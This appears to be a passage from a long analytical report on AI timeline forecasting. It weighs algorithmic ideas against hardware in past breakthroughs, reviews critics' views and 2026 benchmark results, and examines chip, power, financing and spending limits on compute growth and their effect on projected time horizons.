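No new idea had transformed AI by early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, which attributes the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. It cites John Crox's finding that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

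The largest error was therefore in K, the part Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of her model. But researchers later measured K roughly, and correcting the error required only a new number within the same framework. That counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the method was empty. However, the corrected date has only been checked against current opinion, because AGI hasn't arrived. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky still describes the timelines as bad and "invalidly arrived-at".

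### Past breakthroughs: idea or hardware?

AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, is the usual example of an idea that became practical only when hardware improved. LeCun had trained networks of the same general type to read handwritten digits in 1989. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming GPUs for about six days. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, the same run would have taken around ten years on 1998 hardware. The photographs weren't available in 1998 either.

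AlexNet needed several tricks for training deep networks as well as GPUs. In 2007, as Yudkowsky recalls, wider networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't train properly. The leading entry that year in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn extra computation into one better model. But AlexNet's tricks were fairly simple, and researchers could hardly have tested them at that scale without GPUs, so hardware and data were probably scarcer than ideas.

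The Transformer is a better example of a scarce idea. Its inventors at Google trained the larger of their original models in three and a half days on eight GPUs, a run that many laboratories could have afforded earlier. Yudkowsky used the Transformer to test Cotra's assumption that the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years. He argued that if this were right, someone using only pre-Transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute.

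The measurements suggest they would have needed much more, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Extending Epoch AI's reported trend to GPT-2, at around 10²¹ FLOP, gives an advantage of about 2,000-fold. The later reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues implies closer to 100-fold. Both are long extrapolations, but even the lower figure is 50 times Yudkowsky's factor of 2.

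He also tested Cotra's halving time on Go. It implies that a program using 2006 methods could have played at professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later. In the records Thompson and colleagues collected, 16 times more compute goes with a gain of about 300 Elo points. The best programs of 2006 trailed professionals by far more than that.

Hardware also mattered because the Transformer, unlike an LSTM, can process all the words of a passage at once during training, which keeps a GPU's many processors busy. The idea was scarce, but it would have been much less useful on chips without that parallelism.

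OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and developers were spending little of their compute on post-training at the time, so a lack of chips wasn't the obstacle. But the method probably needed a strong pre-trained model to start from. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was strong enough, the idea was missing for about 18 months. Astral Codex Ten doesn't count reasoning models as the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted, although they changed the trend in time horizons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists them among improvements that a measure of efficiency can't really capture.

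In these cases, researchers found the missing idea within a few years of having suitable hardware. This gives some support to forecasters who assume that ideas follow compute. But a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out any idea that researchers have needed for 30 years and still not found.

### What today's critics say is missing

LeCun thinks the missing piece is an understanding of the physical world. He was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and has founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict what will happen if a system takes a certain action. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he argues that language models do well at code and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is much less predictable.

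One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a child and a language model take in. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports his calculation that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or 115 terabytes in total. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at 3 bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes.

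The comparison doesn't prove much. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a terabyte of video may teach less than a terabyte of text. People who are blind from birth receive almost no visual data and still learn to do every kind of intellectual work. The comparison is also an argument against training on text alone, and developers already train on images and video.

LeCun's argument about driving is stronger. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he said, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere (quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). He was replying to Elon Musk, who had used the word "superintelligence" after an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open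 problem about prime numbers, with help from Claude. Readers objected that the teenager had 17 years of prior learning and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Both objections are fair, but a system that needs so much more practice may well be learning in a worse way.

Other critics point out that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn a job by doing it as a new employee would. Sutton is one of them, though his *Bitter Lesson* is a standard defence of relying on compute. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, and he considers it "totally curable". So you can believe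 that general methods using computation win in the end and still think the right one isn't here yet.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks generalise unreliably to cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

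Karpathy's view is less clear. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models couldn't learn continually. But his October 2026 post, as reported in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, describes a few thousand insiders with "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most professionals see only a modest benefit. He gave no new date for AGI. According to IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*, the gains are clearest where people can state the goal and check the result, so it's unclear from the post whether continual learning matters for other tasks.

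Someone can believe that ideas are missing and still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. He must think someone will solve these problems quickly. LeCun and Hassabis might agree on much of the list and disagree mainly about how hard the problems are.

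### What the benchmarks show

François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so they should be a good test of whether language models lack something basic. Soon after co-founding the ARC Prize, he called these models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet repeats this claim in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and adds that no model has come close to passing the tests, a statement the scores no longer support.

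Gemini 3.1 Pro has scored 98% on the first version of the test. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

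Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model remembers. The 62.7% comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all models. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Better memory management outside the network closed nearly all of the gap to a perfect score. This weakens the case that memory requires a new kind of network, at least for tasks as short as these. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

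FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors across the FrontierMath benchmark in June, which left 43 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. But the corrections can't plausibly explain a rise of this size.

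These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models could never do such things. They don't show that compute alone was enough, because developers publish little about their methods and may have had several important ideas in those months. Whether it was enough may not matter much for forecasting, because if developers keep finding such ideas at the same rate, the trend already includes their effect.

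LeCun's view fits these scores better than Chollet's because he expects success at code and mathematics and failure in the physical world. The scores give his view only limited support, since he made his statement in October, after they came out. He still proposes a good test, which is whether robots can learn unfamiliar household tasks with a few hours of practice. Success using scaled-up versions of current methods would seriously weaken his position, which would look much stronger if robots still couldn't do this after several more years of compute growth.

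### Putting an unknown idea into a forecast

A forecaster can allow for unknown ideas by spreading probability over a wide range of compute requirements, as Cotra did. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. This distribution was still too narrow at the early end, with less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who noticed in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices. Those values turned out to be wrong, and the wide range of compute requirements couldn't make up for the error.

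A wide range also treats the missing idea as though more compute would eventually replace it. Someone who takes LeCun or Sutton seriously needs a separate path, in which present methods never work and researchers have some chance each year of finding one that does. Let w be the probability that present methods are enough and h the yearly chance of discovery otherwise. Suppose that the requirement for present methods is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10³⁷ effective FLOP. With the earlier starting point of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 12-fold annual growth, and assuming that a new method would run on existing chips, the chance of AGI within t years is

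w × (1.08t − 0.3)/10 + (1 − w) × (1 − (1 − h)ᵗ)

where the first fraction stops rising at 1.

| Chance that present methods are enough | Yearly chance of discovery | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Not needed | 51% | 100% |
| 70% | 10% | 48% | 90% |
| 70% | 3% | 40% | 78% |
| 30% | 10% | 44% | 76% |
| 30% | 3% | 25% | 48% |

The inputs are invented, but comparing the rows is useful. If researchers have a 10% chance of finding the idea each year, someone who doubts present methods should have nearly the same five-year forecast as someone who trusts them. Their forecasts should differ much more if discovery is slow.

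There's no good way to estimate the yearly chance of finding a big new idea. Counting AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models as three big ideas since 2012 gives about 20% a year, but this count uses hindsight to decide what is big. The odds also depend on how many ideas are missing and whether researchers can search for them all at once. At 20% a year for each idea, researchers have an 89% chance of finding a single missing idea within ten years. If they need three and can search for all of them at once, the chance of finding all three is 71%. If each idea becomes findable only after the one before it, the chance falls to 32%.

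The yearly chance of a discovery probably depends on compute. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and ideas like the Transformer show their full value only in large runs. More compute could therefore bring a discovery closer even if present methods are a dead end. A model with a fixed yearly chance leaves this out. Using only a wide range of compute requirements is also a mistake, because progress in such a model depends entirely on compute and a trend in efficiency.

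A forecaster who adds a discovery path also loses most of the warning that compute trends provide. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects a successor to language models that would need very little compute to reach AGI. If he is right, the necessary chips already exist, and counting them can't help predict when someone will have the idea. Yudkowsky recommends planning for no more than two years of warning. This is sensible advice for anyone who puts much weight on the discovery path, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how likely AGI is by 2035.

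## What limits the supply of compute itself?

Forecasting AI timelines from compute requires predicting how much compute will be available, and most modellers do this by extending a trend in chips or spending. That trend depends on chip factories, memory makers, power stations, building sites and lenders. A shortage in any one of them can leave the others with capacity they can't use.

### From silicon wafer to working data centre

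Accelerators are made on silicon wafers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's. TSMC had spare wafer capacity in 2024. In a study that year of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the process used to make them. Nvidia could also have outbid other customers for more wafers. Apple alone had bought about 90% of the output of TSMC's newest process in 2023.

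Packaging, the step in which TSMC joins each finished chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), was scarcer. The stacks sit close enough to the chip to supply it with data quickly. Packaging needs complex equipment and specially trained staff. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, to about 34,000 wafers a month, but packaging still limited how many AI chips it could deliver. HBM was also scarce, and its makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Much of their growth came from converting production lines for ordinary memory, which is quicker than building a new factory but leaves less memory for phones and computers.

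Once made, accelerators need buildings, cooling and electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the servers, network and cooling. Epoch AI gives 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour as a typical price for data centres. At that price, the electricity costs about $1,300 a year, compared with $30,000 for the GPU, so a developer short of power can afford to pay several times the normal price.

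Paying more doesn't always get a data centre its power sooner. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten, and a new US power plant had to wait an average of five years for a connection to the grid. Transformers could take up to two years to arrive. Other companies can also object to a power deal. Amazon had a contract for 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of the cost of the grid.

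A rich buyer can therefore overcome some shortages within months by outbidding other buyers for wafers, memory or electricity. This stops working once AI is the main customer. Supply then grows only as fast as companies can build new factories and power lines.

### The 2024 study of growth to 2030

Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain 10% to 40% of the supply.

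| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

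Taking all four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and almost exactly what fourfold annual growth would produce. Power seemed likely to run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run needs 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last 3 times longer. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

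To see whether a developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of that into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

Latency is the only one of the four constraints that more money or materials can't directly relieve. A developer has to finish training a model on one batch of text before starting the next. Extra chips can process a bigger batch, but beyond a certain size a bigger batch teaches the model little more. Extra chips also don't shorten the time signals take to pass through the network's layers, which Epoch AI estimated at no less than about 120 microseconds per layer. In its example, a model with 700 trillion parameters trains on batches of 60 million tokens. At the Chinchilla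 ratio it needs about 230 million batches, so to finish in nine months it must process each in a tenth of a second. That run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than anyone is planning. Slower links between servers lower the limit on training compute, to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP in another of the study's examples.

### What has changed since

The 2024 study's power estimate already looks too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. About 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022. If the country has the same share of the power, it already had over 20 GW. The 2024 study projected 30 GW there by 2030, and its growth rate implied only 6 or 7 GW by the end of 2025. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. In December 2025, four of Epoch AI's researchers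 argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Individual sites have grown quickly too. The largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2026 the largest was a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts its electrical power at about 1.1 GW and its cost at $35 billion. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

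Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site doubles every 10 months in power and every 7 months in computing capacity. Computing capacity grows faster because chips deliver roughly 40% more computation per watt each year. If the power trend continued from 1.1 GW, one site could supply the 6 GW by the second half of 2028. Developers could also spread the run across several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

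Chip supply is also ahead of schedule. The 2024 study estimated that a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, and that one developer could get that many only if the world had about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. At recent growth rates, the total would pass 100 million in 2027.

The outlook for data depends on repetition, synthetic text and model design (see the section on data). Latency hasn't been a constraint yet, and Nvidia has adopted one of the study's suggested remedies by linking 72 GPUs in a rack as tightly as it used to link 8 in a server.

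Training runs are still much smaller than these limits, for reasons other than physical supply. The largest publicly known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 40% of full speed, would have produced about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 12 times as much, but OpenAI needed most of those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Forecasting the size of training runs therefore requires predicting how developers will divide their chips, as well as how many they will have.

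### How fast is capacity growing?

Epoch AI published two growth rates in 2026 that seem to disagree. In January, it reported that the computing capacity of AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. In October, it reported that new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every 9 months.

Both rates measure growth in the amount of computing power sold each quarter. The January page describes its figure as growth in total available capacity, but its method section shows a trend fitted to quarterly sales. The rates differ because the January trend includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the October trend starts after that year. The change from 7 months to 9 therefore doesn't mean that growth suddenly slowed during 2026.

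Growth may still be slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but not enough to rule out chance. Nvidia was also between generations of chips and had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

The total stock of chips has been growing a little faster than sales. In 2025 it tripled, while the amount added was 2.7 times what it had been in 2024. If 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 was triple the year before, then companies added about 13 million that year. At 2.5-fold growth they would add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027:

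| End of year | Added during the year | Total stock | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6× |

The stock's growth falls towards 2.5-fold even though sales don't slow. A forecaster who used 3.3-fold growth for these two years would expect 218 million by the end of 2027, or 60% more.

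More chips have also been sold than are running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimated that of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% within five. With the later figure of 2.5-fold growth for the world, they would reach 80% in three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry's.

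### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI staff predicted that this growth would slow down soon, because larger investments take longer to complete. Their essay lists the main obstacle at each level of spending by a single laboratory (Epoch AI calls the delay a lead time):

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
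| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Since investors like to see results from one step before funding the next, a longer lead time delays every later funding decision. In the essay's example, OpenAI has $15 billion worth of compute and increases it 2.2-fold a year. It would have $1 trillion worth around 2030 if that growth continued, but the delays would push this to around 2035.

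These lead times are rough estimates. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, a job that usually takes a year or two. Permits can add years, since US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, but a company can apply before it has raised the money. The essay also gives the extra delay per tenfold increase as a year in one place and eight months in another, and says it could be only four months.

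The predicted slowdown hadn't reached the two leading developers by late 2026. OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute that year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI).

One reason is that leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent sites from other companies. When they sign a contract for a site that somebody else started years ago, most of the lead time has already passed. They can do this only while other companies have sites to offer, and the laboratories' growing share of the world's compute suggests this won't last many more years. The essay's argument may be right about world supply but several years too early for the leading laboratories.

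### Who pays for it?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and they told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI projected in June that this spending would exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

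OpenAI has no profits to draw on, and its plans have changed since 2024, when the press reported that it was planning a single campus with Microsoft, called Stargate, with up to 5 GW by 2030. Stargate is now a $500 billion programme spread over several US sites. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that these sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI internally forecasts that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Stargate alone is unlikely to provide that much so soon, so OpenAI will probably have to rent the rest. It signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in early 2026.

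A laboratory can also get others to borrow for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US data centres. Lenders have since provided nearly that much in two sets of deals.

In the larger deal, investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to a new company that exists only to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. The main part of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't support, pays 8.5%.

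The smaller set raised $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. A company called Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay. The lenders are providing about three times as much per gigawatt for the chips as for the buildings.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026, which supports this conclusion and counts against the idea that investors always wait for results before funding the next step. But Anthropic is the most favorable example, since few companies have ever grown so fast. Most of the lenders also relied on Broadcom and Google as guarantors, and the two companies can't back an unlimited number of such deals. Both sell to the AI industry, so a slump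 that stopped Anthropic's payments would hurt them too.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028, for several laboratories. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost almost $700 billion.

### How long can spending grow?

Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world GDP and equal to about 3% of US GDP. Investment in computing infrastructure within the United States was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. The growth rate of spending matters much more at this size than it did when spending was a negligible share of the economy.

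AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending that grows by 70% buys about 2.2 times as much new compute. Faster growth in compute requires faster growth in spending. Suppose spending is $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI does:

| Annual growth in new compute | Annual growth in spending | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | None | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
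| 2.2× | 1.7× | $1.7 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.9× | $1.9 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 4× | 3.1× | $3.1 trillion | $29 trillion |

A trillion dollars is nearly 1% of world output, so the figures in the last column are also roughly percentages of world output. Quadrupling new compute every year would cost more than a quarter of world output by 2030, unless AI had made the economy much larger by then. Even growing it 2.5-fold each year, as in recent years, would cost around 7%. Epoch AI argues that compute can't keep scaling at its recent pace "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

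How soon money limits the supply of compute depends on how much the economy and AI revenue grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February, so together they were earning less than a tenth of what the world was spending on AI infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure serves other purposes, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. But for these two companies to use most of the world's AI compute, their revenue has to keep multiplying. Epoch AI gives reasons to expect growth to slow as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. They would run out of easy improvements and new customers, and growth would fall from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and below.

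The first row of the table shows that compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Each year the industry would add more compute than the year before, because its chips would be slightly better. The next section covers how much such a slowdown would delay AI.

War or politics could also interrupt funding. In an April 2026 analysis of the war in Iran, Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the expansion, but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf states.

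### Why raw FLOP can mislead

All these counts are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. A chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak rate counts as 2.3 H100s, regardless of its memory.

A chip's FLOP per second is a fairly good guide to its speed in training, where it works on thousands of tokens at once and spends most of its time on arithmetic. But a trained language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the parameters from memory. For example, a chip might do 10¹⁵ operations a second, read 3 terabytes a second, and run a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Reading the parameters would take 23 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, would take 0.14 milliseconds. Doubling the speed of the memory would nearly halve the time per token, while doubling the chip's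 FLOP per second would barely change it.

Serving several users together helps, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With about 170 users, this chip would spend equal time on reading and arithmetic. But it must also store and read a separate record of each user's session. An AI agent that works on a task for hours builds up a very long record, so the memory may fill up long before the chip reaches 170 users.

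Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 comes close to isolating the effect of memory. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200's memory is faster and 76% larger. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, yet it runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm.

The links between chips also matter, because large models don't fit on one chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to travel to whichever chips hold the parts of the network it needs. An engineer's notes on a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GPUs performed up to 100 times better than H100s, mostly because of the links (jianyuh (2026), *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*). By peak operations, each of the newest GPUs in these racks counts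 as only about 2.5 H100s. The 100-fold figure is a best case and partly reflects less precise arithmetic, but it shows how much benchmark performance can differ from peak operations.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). A forecaster who estimated the supply of AI labour from FLOP alone would have underestimated it by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

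Raw FLOP could just as easily overstate capacity in another year. If memory were scarcer than processors, chipmakers might sell accelerators with less memory relative to their processing power, and the count of H100-equivalents would rise faster than the amount of work they could do. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory can deliver two to three times more data per second with each generation of chips, but the delay before the data starts to arrive hasn't shortened.

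Even 4.6-fold growth may fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In the underlying analysis, Epoch AI expected a shortage to hit long agent tasks hardest, raise the price of the best models, and move ordinary users to smaller ones.

### Does a power or money limit refute the compute assumption?

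A developer may have the money and ideas for a larger model but be unable to find a site with enough electricity. More compute would still speed up its progress, so compute still limits AI, and electricity limits compute. However, the forecast that compute will stay on its trend no longer holds. The forecaster has to redo that projection based on what limits the supply of compute, such as memory factories and grid connections, but the rest of the model can stay as it is.

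A physical shortage of chips or power supports the claim that compute is the binding constraint, while a shortage only of money weakens it. By the earlier reasoning about budgets, a developer that can buy as many chips as it can pay for will divide its spending so that an extra dollar is worth as much spent on researchers or data as on chips.

Compute's dependence on investment also makes it harder to tell whether a compute slowdown caused a stall in AI progress or resulted from it. Lenders and shareholders pay for chips because they expect revenue, which depends on how useful the models are. If progress stalled because developers lacked the right data or a new idea, revenue would disappoint, investors would pull back, and purchases of compute would slow a year or two later. A forecaster who saw both ability and compute level off could easily conclude that a compute shortage had caused the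 stall. But if the models stopped improving while compute was still growing fast, a shortage of compute probably wasn't the reason.

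## How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

If compute growth slows, a forecast that extends the old trend will put AI milestones too early. The size of the error depends on how closely AI ability follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

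Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so halving its growth rate means it doubles once a year. If time horizons double every four months now, they would then double every eight. Going from one-week tasks to 32-week tasks, which is five doublings, would take 40 months instead of 20.

### From compute to time horizon

The model starts with effective compute:

horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function that turns their product into a time horizon. Next, Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency improves through experiments:

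improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experimental compute. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Whitfill and colleagues left research labour out of this equation because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because doing so simplifies the mathematics. They acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, since AI labour cannot speed up research in their model.

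If experimental compute grows steadily, the extra experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas eventually balance, and efficiency settles at a steady growth rate:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues expect efficiency to adjust to a change in compute growth within months. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total compute used for research and development, which gives their main result:

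growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so in this model s must have been constant too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, doubling total compute makes the horizon about 1.85 times longer. Roughly half of that gain comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms produced by extra experiments.

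The historical data can't show that compute is responsible for all of this, since staff and spending on data grew too. The causal claim comes from the equation for efficiency. If efficiency kept improving at its old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

| What happens to efficiency when compute growth halves | Horizon doubling time | Time for five doublings |
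|---|---|---|
| Its growth halves too | 8 months | 40 months |
| It slows a little less, because staff numbers keep growing | 7.3 months | 36 months |
| It keeps growing as before | 5.4 months | 27 months |

The middle row comes from an appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add labour back into their model. They use an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, give labour two-thirds of the weight, and assume that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. With the 2.3-fold growth in research labour cited earlier, their formula gives about 38%. They argue that if chip purchases slowed, hiring probably would too, since the same investment pays for both, in which case the full 50% applies.

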